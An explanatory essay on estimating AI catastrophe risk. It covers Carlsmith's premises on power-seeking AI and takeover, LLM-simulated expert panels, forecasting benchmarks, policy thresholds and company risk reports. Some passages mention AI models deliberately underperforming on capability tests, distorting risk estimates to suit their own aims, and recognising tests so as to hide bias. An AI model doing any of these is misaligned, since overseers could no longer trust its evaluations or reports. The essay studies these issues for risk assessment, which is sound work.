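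A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors with arrows leading to it, so a single factor such as "attacker's skill" can affect many steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks partly because analysts can update them as real evidence arrives, but notes that a useful one would need many variables. Each arrow also adds questions for experts. If a step depends on three yes-or-no factors, they have to estimate its probability for each of the eight combinations of answers.

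In SaferAI's simple version, experts estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the one before. Each simulation run takes all its values from the same expert, so an expert's general pessimism carries through every step. But the models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

They also assume that the benchmark scores accurately measure what a model can do. If a model is more capable than its scores indicate, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on those scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that a realistic allowance for this would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in the risk models.

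### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to split up the risk of an AI takeover is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as science or hacking, and that use a good understanding of the world to make and carry out plans. He split the argument that such systems could cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and estimated the probability of each one assuming that the earlier premises are true.

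| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
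| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is very sensitive to modest changes in the probabilities. It would be 12% if the first five were each ten points higher, and 1.8% if they were each ten points lower. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Some of Yudkowsky's criticisms could apply here. The third premise isn't strictly necessary, because even if safe systems were only slightly harder to build, one careless company might still build a dangerous one. Carlsmith's 5% excludes that route and catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, so it isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI. He is harder to accuse of avoiding high probabilities, since he gave one premise 80% and another 95%.

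Others have worked through the same argument and reached very different estimates. Among the reviewers whose estimates Carlsmith collected, the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it above 77%. The company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters about the premises, and Carlsmith published their answers in 2023. The superforecasters typically put the overall risk far lower than he did.

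Two other results make it doubtful that the list of premises caused the superforecasters' low figures. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered a direct question about extinction from AI by 2100, without a list of steps, and their median was only 0.38%. (Extinction is a narrower outcome than Carlsmith's, though the deadline was 30 years later.) Soares reached more than 77% using the same six premises that others used to reach less than 1%. The layout may make an estimate a few times higher or lower, but it can't explain a gap that large, so most of the difference must come from what people already believe about AI.

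The premises are more useful for finding where people disagree. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both sides gave about a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100, so arguing about Carlsmith's first premise would probably achieve little. They would do better to discuss whether such systems would seek power and whether people could stop them.

Anyone summarising a group's answers to such premises should multiply each person's probabilities before taking a median. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions with 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, which have a median of 9%.

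### Coarse bands instead of percentages

An analyst who doubts that experts can tell 40% from 65% might prefer a coarser scale. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues place the likelihood of a harm in one of several broad bands and its severity on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. A matrix converts the two ratings into one of ten risk levels. They calculate the likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI has the dangerous capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm.

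Using only three factors leaves less room for the multiple stage fallacy and lets an assessor cover many dangers quickly. The method starts with a systematic survey of a model's abilities and how they could cause harm, so it is less likely than SaferAI's nine scenarios to miss a route to harm. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming", but an assessor can use the coarse bands to decide which ones to model in detail.

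Multiplying three rough estimates also leaves wide uncertainty. If each probability is between 1% and 10%, their product could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand. A simulation that treated the three probabilities as independent, and each as equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, would give a 90% range of about one in 210,000 to one in 4,700. This range is much narrower, but the extra precision comes entirely from those two assumptions.

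Coarse bands can hide changes a company ought to notice. If each band covers a factor of ten, the SaferAI pilot's baseline of 25% and its highest estimate of 65% fall in the same band, so a model that more than doubled criminals' success rate at that step would not change the assessment.

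## Language models in place of human experts

SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine models of cyberattack because the process took so much work. With nine experts each making 50 estimates in each of two rounds, one model requires 900 estimates, which take weeks or months to collect. Covering all nine this way could have taken about 8,000 estimates, so Murray and colleagues used a language model in place of the experts for the other eight. Researchers later repeated the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes, for about $11. If such estimates were as good as human ones, a company could afford a new risk estimate for every AI model it builds.

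### How a simulated panel works

The organiser first writes personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary experts. A cyber panel might include a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. A program sends each description to a language model, along with the question, the evidence and the baseline figure. All five personas can run on the same model. Each persona produces an estimate and a reason without access to the other answers. As in a human Delphi study, an anonymous summary of the answers then goes to every persona, each one revises or confirms its estimate, and the organiser averages the results.

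SaferAI's version used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stopped after one round, because a second round had not significantly changed the quality of the estimates in early experiments. Human panels usually become more accurate between rounds, so this is a first hint that each persona added little information the others lacked. A cybersecurity expert then checked all the model's estimates for implausible values.

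### Testing estimates that nobody can look up

Nobody knows the true effect of a future AI model on ransomware, so nobody can score a panel's estimate of it. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose tests that any reliable panel ought to pass, while accepting that a panel could pass them and still be wrong. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber study, so the two projects aren't fully independent.)

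In the main test, the researchers hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the scores and descriptions of other systems. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. On Cybench, the error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. When the same models were asked to recall the scores without this evidence, the errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points, so the panels were doing more than recalling memorized scores.

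The predictions were also well calibrated. On the two benchmarks with 40 tasks, the gap between predicted and actual success rates was no larger than chance would produce. On the third, CyberGym, which has enough tasks (1,507) to reveal smaller errors, the predictions were off by 2 to 4.5 percentage points.

The panels' estimates also changed in response to evidence. The estimates of benchmark scores improved as the researchers added information about the systems. In a separate exercise on melting ice sheets, adding measurements made after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates of future sea-level rise by 11 to 28%. This drop does not show whether the estimates changed by the right amount.

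Filling a gap in a table of scores is much easier than most of what a risk model requires. Given only anonymous scores, one persona used the fairly even steps between them to place the missing score where a step seemed to be absent. Risk models need estimates such as how many criminal gangs will take up a new tool, for which there is no such table.

Agreement with human panels is harder to interpret. In SaferAI's 2025 pilot, the two groups of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the more worried group, so it differed from the other group by at least 11.6. For the ice sheets, the simulated panels estimated a contribution to sea level of about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120.

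### The same ransomware attack, estimated by people and models

SaferAI compared its simulated experts with the nine human ones on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if a model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 40% too low, its total is 78% too low. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large, and that the difference grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

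The simulated experts also varied less among themselves. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts gave more weight to very large losses, which is sensible when nobody has seen such a system. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. Sometimes they even gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones as well. (SaferAI allows that its ranking of the tasks may have been at fault.)

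Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to two other models, and the errors had no consistent direction, so an analyst can't correct the models' answers simply by scaling them up. The table shows the panels' median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks. The last row is the product of the two above it, so it is only a rough guide.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
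|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's total is 30% below the human total, and Opus 4.1's is 13 times the human total. A reader could not have predicted this gap from the models' reasons, because both sets of reasons included the same limits on growth, such as policing and a crowded market. The models differed in their estimates of how much growth those limits would allow.

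### How good models are at forecasting

A stronger argument for simulated experts is that AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. The main evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. Some questions come from prediction markets and the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

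An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and that the trend pointed to parity in November 2026. AI systems may have reached parity sooner. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the best of them, built by the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it. If the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large 41% of the time.

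The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the baseline and plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

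Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that entrants receive the current market price on the market questions, and that this price is already a good forecast. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. An entrant can therefore do well by staying near a price that many other people have worked out, but no comparable market price exists for an AI catastrophe.

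AI systems have also started to win open competitions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had earlier described such successes as closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head contests. Preseen came third in the spring cup but missed the top five in the summer one, so luck clearly plays a part. In stricter comparisons, teams of professional forecasters beat teams of bots all four times, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But the latest of these comparisons covered the second quarter of 2025, and the systems have improved a great deal since.

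Even if language models have reached parity on such questions, risk models depend on conditional forecasts, such as how often an attack would succeed if criminals had an AI with certain abilities. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but still think language models are worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

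Models and people are also poor at forecasting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. This summer they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026, and the essay counts this forecast as a failure.

Methods that win forecasting tournaments may also be unsuitable for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Many of the most successful bot makers stop their systems from giving very high or very low probabilities, because one confident mistake can lose all the points gained in a season. A system that never goes below 1% can do very well on elections and share prices and still overstate a 0.01% risk a hundredfold.

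### Five personas, one model

Five human experts who agree have usually had different careers and made different mistakes. Five personas on one model share its training, so they are likely to share its errors. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of $\rho$, a panel of $n$ is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, five personas are worth 1.19 experts and a thousand are worth 1.25.

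Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the personas affected the estimates. In the first round, changing the persona but not the model moved an estimate by 2.4 points on average, compared with 4.8 points for changing the model but not the persona. After the personas had seen the summary, the difference between them shrank to 0.5 points, so the final answers from one model alone would have looked nearly unanimous. The difference between models was still 4.4 points.

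Asking for a more unusual persona doesn't seem to help. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a forecasting AI is prompted to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what those views imply.

The ransomware study shows how a shared error can survive discussion. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question didn't make clear whether the average ransom should include victims who pay nothing. It was meant to exclude them, and human experts started from $550,000. On each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth persona in the Opus 4.1 panel used the intended reading and answered $575,000. After the summary mentioned that one expert was much higher than the rest, it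 described itself as an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000.

*AI forecasting in 2026* finds strong evidence that combining model families improves forecasts, and little sign that combining personas does. This is a good reason to use models from several companies, but those models may still make similar judgements, because companies train them on much of the same text. Four of five personas made the same choice about the ransom on both OpenAI's model and Anthropic's. In the pilot study, both models gave estimates of 51 to 61% for a benchmark task called Unbreakable, while the human experts gave 30 to 39%. The experts had noticed that the task took people a long time without being technically very hard. The models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty.

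Human experts also share errors, such as underestimating AI progress. But an organiser can look for experts with different training and experience, while there are only a few leading AI companies to choose models from.

### Answers the model may have read

A simulated panel can agree with human experts because their answers were in the models' training data. This is unlikely for the ransomware study, which SaferAI published after the training data of both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended. The ice-sheet study came out in 2019, so it could have been in the training data, but the models' estimates for 2050 were so far from the human ones that they evidently weren't copied.

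Researchers testing a model's forecasts have to use a model trained before the answers appeared, or questions that nobody has answered yet, because telling a model to ignore answers in its training data does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to pretend they didn't know the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that really lacked that information.

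Estimates that are independent of published opinion are hardest to get from language models for the largest risks. Any recent model was probably trained on the 2022 tournament's figures for extinction, Carlsmith's six premises and many arguments about both. If it answers 3%, that could be a fresh judgement or a blend of published opinions, and a blend shouldn't count as a separate estimate. Organisers could learn a little by changing a detail of the question, such as the deadline or the number of deaths, and checking whether the answer changes sensibly or stays near a well-known published figure.

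### A model judging the danger of AI

An AI model's estimate of how dangerous AI is may be biased. The model's developer controls its training and has a commercial interest in a low estimate. If the model has aims of its own, it might also have a reason to distort the estimate. Because one model can supply thousands of figures, even a slight bias could affect an entire risk assessment.

There seems to be no direct study of whether language models play down the danger of AI, and the existing results don't show a simple pattern of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a much lower total than the human experts in the ransomware scenario, which looks suspicious by itself. But Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave far higher figures for attackers and attempts. Ordinary differences in judgement could explain both results.

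Human experts have interests too, and some work for AI companies. A model is also easier to test for bias than a person. Researchers could describe the same tool to it as its own developer's product, as a rival's, and as a skilled human assistant available at the same price, then compare its estimates of how much the tool would help an attacker. A lower estimate for its own developer's product would be a clear warning of bias. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the model is unbiased, because it might recognise the test and hide its bias.

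### What to use them for

The best-supported use of language models is checking the questions. Both simulated panels' ransom estimates started below the figure for attacks without AI, and the researchers found out why by reading the personas' reasons and working. Once they had clarified the wording, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. In SaferAI's pilot, two human experts misread a question and nobody noticed until after the workshop. A rehearsal with a simulated panel costs a few dollars and might have caught that. Organisers should read both the working a model produces before its answer and the reasons it gives, because Opus 4.1's written reasons never mentioned the multiplication.

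Models can also draft questions, summarise incident reports and point out estimates that contradict each other. These studies didn't test drafting, but a person can check a draft against its sources. Experts should write down their own estimates before they see a model's, to avoid anchoring. Organisers shouldn't send confidential details of weaknesses or attacks to an outside company's model.

The case for replacing the panel is much weaker. A model's estimate of a probability close to a well-documented baseline may be good enough for a first pass if someone who knows the field reviews it. Estimates of the number of attackers or the amount of damage depend too much on which model the organiser chooses. SaferAI has compared people and models on only one scenario. A better test would have human experts estimate three or four of the nine scenarios, picked at random, and use the model's errors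 on those to judge how far to trust it on the rest.

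## Whether the estimates can guide policy

A larger comparison of human and simulated panels could show whether their figures agree, but not whether governments should act on them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments shouldn't act on estimates of the risk of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom. They argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for the evidence.

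Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. An astronomer can use a theory. A forecaster who can't explain a number can cite a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI can't be justified in any of these ways, so governments shouldn't base policy on them. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies.

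### Reference classes and theories

People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Defenders of forecasting point out that no event has a single correct reference class. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. A forecaster can try several classes and see how much the resulting estimates differ. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. But for AI, the estimates would probably differ by orders of magnitude, so this method could at best support a very wide range.

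Their example of a good theory is asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain, but this assumption is far shakier and doesn't address control. Joe Carlsmith's six premises are a partial theory, but people who used them still disagreed enormously. These two parts of the argument are largely right for extinction.

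They are much weaker for misuse, because criminals leave records. Murray and colleagues describe a study of AI-assisted hacking that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Its researchers looked for the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources each one needs. A record with no disasters is also informative. No deliberate biological attack since 1945 has killed 100,000 people, and 80 years without one would be unlikely (less than a 5% chance) if the yearly risk were above about 3.7%. AI could push the risk above that limit, but the record gives forecasters a starting point. People can also soon check a forecast of next year's ransomware losses.

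### Track records and rare events

The third justification, a good forecasting record, fails for a different reason. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The first expects three of the events to happen, and the second expects 0.3.

| Events that happen | Chance if 1% is right | Chance if 0.1% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 74% |
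| 1 | 15% | 22% |
| 2 | 22% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 23% | 0.3% |

Three hundred questions would often be enough to tell the two forecasters apart. If none of the events happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 15 to 1. If three happen, it favours the first by 68 to 1, and if only one happens, it barely favours either. But nobody can observe 300 independent chances of an AI catastrophe, and a forecaster's record on other rare events may not carry over to AI.

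Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. They conclude that overestimates of rare risks are undetectable.

That is too strong, because their calculation assumes the two people forecast different events, so luck doesn't cancel out. If both answer the same questions, a rough calculation gives around a hundred thousand questions under either rule, and about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. An organiser could collect a thousand such questions about ordinary events. The practical conclusion is still the same for AI catastrophe, however.

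Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that logarithmic scoring pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range, because the penalty is infinite if they say 0% and the event happens. But as they acknowledge in a note, a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average. Someone who thinks that 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right should therefore report 0.505%. This is close to the high end, but it is also the correct figure for calculating expected deaths.

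Karger and colleagues respond to the objection about long-range accuracy by arguing that even if forecasting tournaments improve foresight only a little, and only for one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive. A government that reviews its rules every year could use early warnings of this kind. But the claim about lives saved rests on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss, a kind of calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

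### Refusing to give a number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide what to do. If it turns down a cheap safety measure because the danger is too remote to justify the cost, it has in effect assumed that the probability is below some level. This assumption is harder to criticise than a published estimate because it is unstated.

Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to avoid numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either.

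They could answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, the principle they use to explain why they discuss reasons the estimates might be too high but not reasons they might be too low. The principle is reasonable, but it is a value judgement about who should bear the consequences of ignorance. Someone who thinks people also need protection from the risks companies take would put the burden of proof on the companies.

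Policy decisions do not always reflect an implicit probability. A minister may reject a measure because of a treaty, a budget rule or an election, and working backwards from that decision would give a probability that no one believes.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise the related demand that regulators wait for strong evidence of harm. They argue that existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. An unprecedented failure also leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation.

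The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and no similar evidence exists for extinction from AI. A demand for evidence can also be sound even if some of the people making it have bad motives. But Casper and colleagues draw a modest conclusion. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, much as banning an ingredient differs from requiring a nutrition label. They think ignorance is a good reason for the second kind, because such rules produce information. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and many reporting rules would qualify. The two sets of demands conflict mainly over costly restrictions.

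### When the number changes the decision

How much the probability matters depends on the measure. Suppose a government is considering three measures against an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion if it happened in the next ten years (all figures are invented). A measure's expected benefit is the catastrophe's probability times its cost times the share of the risk that the measure removes.

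| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Benefit at 0.1% | Benefit at 1% | Benefit at 10% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | $0.2 billion | 5% | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | 0.04% |
| Stronger security and safeguards | $10 billion | 20% | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion | 0.5% |
| Two-year halt to larger models | $300 billion | 50% | $5 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion | 6% |

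The audits are worth their cost at all three probabilities, so a government can introduce them without settling whether the probability is 0.1% or 10%. The halt is worthwhile only at 10%. Before paying for a panel, officials could work out the break-even point and ask the experts only whether they think the probability is above or below it. That is easier to answer than a request for an exact estimate, but the answers won't help much if the panel is split around 6%.

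The third column matters just as much, because the break-even point would be 30% if the halt removed 10% of the risk instead of half. Panels have put much more effort into estimating the risk than into estimating how a policy would change it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why a policy's effect is so hard to estimate for AI. AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean, whereas the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody intervenes is well defined. A panel therefore has to say which measures it assumes, as in the paired forecasts about Illinois's audit law.

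The table also assumes that the loss is limited. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes almost any measure look worthwhile at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational. Anyone who counts stakes this large should also count the small chance that a measure makes extinction more likely, for instance by letting a careless developer take the lead. The decision then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, and nobody can estimate that difference.

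### Ranges instead of single figures

A panel that can't defend 1% may be able to defend "between 0.1% and 10%". Peter Walley developed a theory of such beliefs in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth exactly $1 to someone who is sure the probability is 1%. Someone who can only give the range would buy the ticket for 10 cents or less and sell it for $10 or more, but wouldn't trade at prices in between.

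A government with a range of probabilities needs a rule for choosing measures, and different rules lead to different choices. If it requires a measure to be worth its cost at every probability in the range, it will introduce the audits and leave the other two undecided. If it plans for the highest probability, it will adopt all three. A third rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the best choice. Under this rule, the government would adopt the safeguards, because adopting them could waste $8 billion while rejecting them could forgo $190 billion. It would reject the halt, because adopting it could waste $295 billion while rejecting it could forgo at most $200 billion.

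In this example, minimising regret always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, 5.05%. The decision therefore still depends on a single number, and that number depends heavily on the top of the range. If the panel had said "up to 15%", the rule would have favoured the halt. Publishing the range is still useful, because the government can see from it which of its decisions are in doubt.

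Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggest that analysts report both their estimate and their confidence in it, covering the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much further information could change the estimate. Waiting for more tests is useful only if they could change the estimate. If six months of testing could move an estimate of 1% to either 0.1% or 10%, it may be best to wait for the results before deciding on the halt.

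Planners can also leave probabilities out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts with the failures of ranking risks by likelihood. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues instead collect very different AI crises and ask which government powers would help in most of them. In their pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule.

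The pilot covered only 13 of 65 powers, and at most two people rated each one, so the ranking is very tentative. The method also isn't neutral just because it leaves out probabilities. It gives every scenario equal weight, so the result depends on which scenarios the planners include. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American planning list involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards it.

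### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies mostly avoid probabilities by making if-then commitments, in which they promise certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, and OpenAI also promises safeguards during its development.

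Mengesha and colleagues like that such a threshold works as a tripwire and doesn't require anyone to predict when a model will cross it. But they point out that companies set different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm a crossing. A capability threshold also ignores the other factors in the risk equation, such as the number of attackers.

The alternative is a threshold stated as a probability of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe two ways a company could use one. It could apply the threshold directly, by estimating each model's risk and holding back any model that exceeds the limit, or indirectly, to decide where to set capability thresholds. They recommend the indirect use for now, because they don't think risk estimates are reliable enough to decide individual releases. They would prefer regulators to set the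 risk thresholds.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1% chance a year that someone uses a model in an attack that kills 1,000 people, and experts expect 20 groups to try each year. Without safeguards, each group's chance of success would have to stay below about 0.05%. If safeguards stop 19 of the 20, the remaining group's chance can be as high as 1%. The company developing the model then picks a test that shows when a model could give a group a 0.05% chance, and promises to have the safeguards ready before any model reaches that level.

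The estimates are just as uncertain as before, but experts make them before any particular release is at stake. Critics can also see that the threshold rests on a guess of 20 groups. A threshold set without such a calculation also implies some level of accepted risk, but nobody can tell what it is. The test can still be a poor choice, especially once models get perfect scores on it.

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed new capability limits under which companies would be required to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed limit, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), on the Greek news site InfoCom. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare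 between companies and doesn't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

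Signatories to the Code must describe scenarios for each risk, model how the harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity, using methods that are at least state of the art. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but it can also be non-numerical, such as a score of "moderate" or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". The Code lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information, but doesn't require a procedure such as Delphi or IDEA. Signatories must refer to capabilities when they set the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and may add risk estimates.

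This flexibility makes sense while the methods are so new, since a compulsory percentage would often be a guess that looked precise. But it lets a company satisfy the rule on estimation with wording that readers interpret in very different ways. A modest improvement would be to require a numerical range beside every verbal rating, and the names, or at least the number, of the people who gave the rating.

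### Risk reports and safety cases

Anthropic mostly gives its estimates in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice for later reports, describes the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy now requires regular Risk Reports, and Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and the second in August. The second raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The system cards repeated this change in September.

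According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, the company also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons in the August report, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Nobody had noticed the gap earlier, so the previous rating assumed stronger protection than was in place. Any estimate of a model's risk should include some probability that a safeguard isn't working as its owners believe.

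OpenAI is putting more emphasis on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases a "north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult.

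The guidelines cover safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents. For example, companies should keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply to this kind of training, not to the use of a finished model. A company could follow all of them without estimating the chance of harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases, and that these and other new requirements were slowing its releases.

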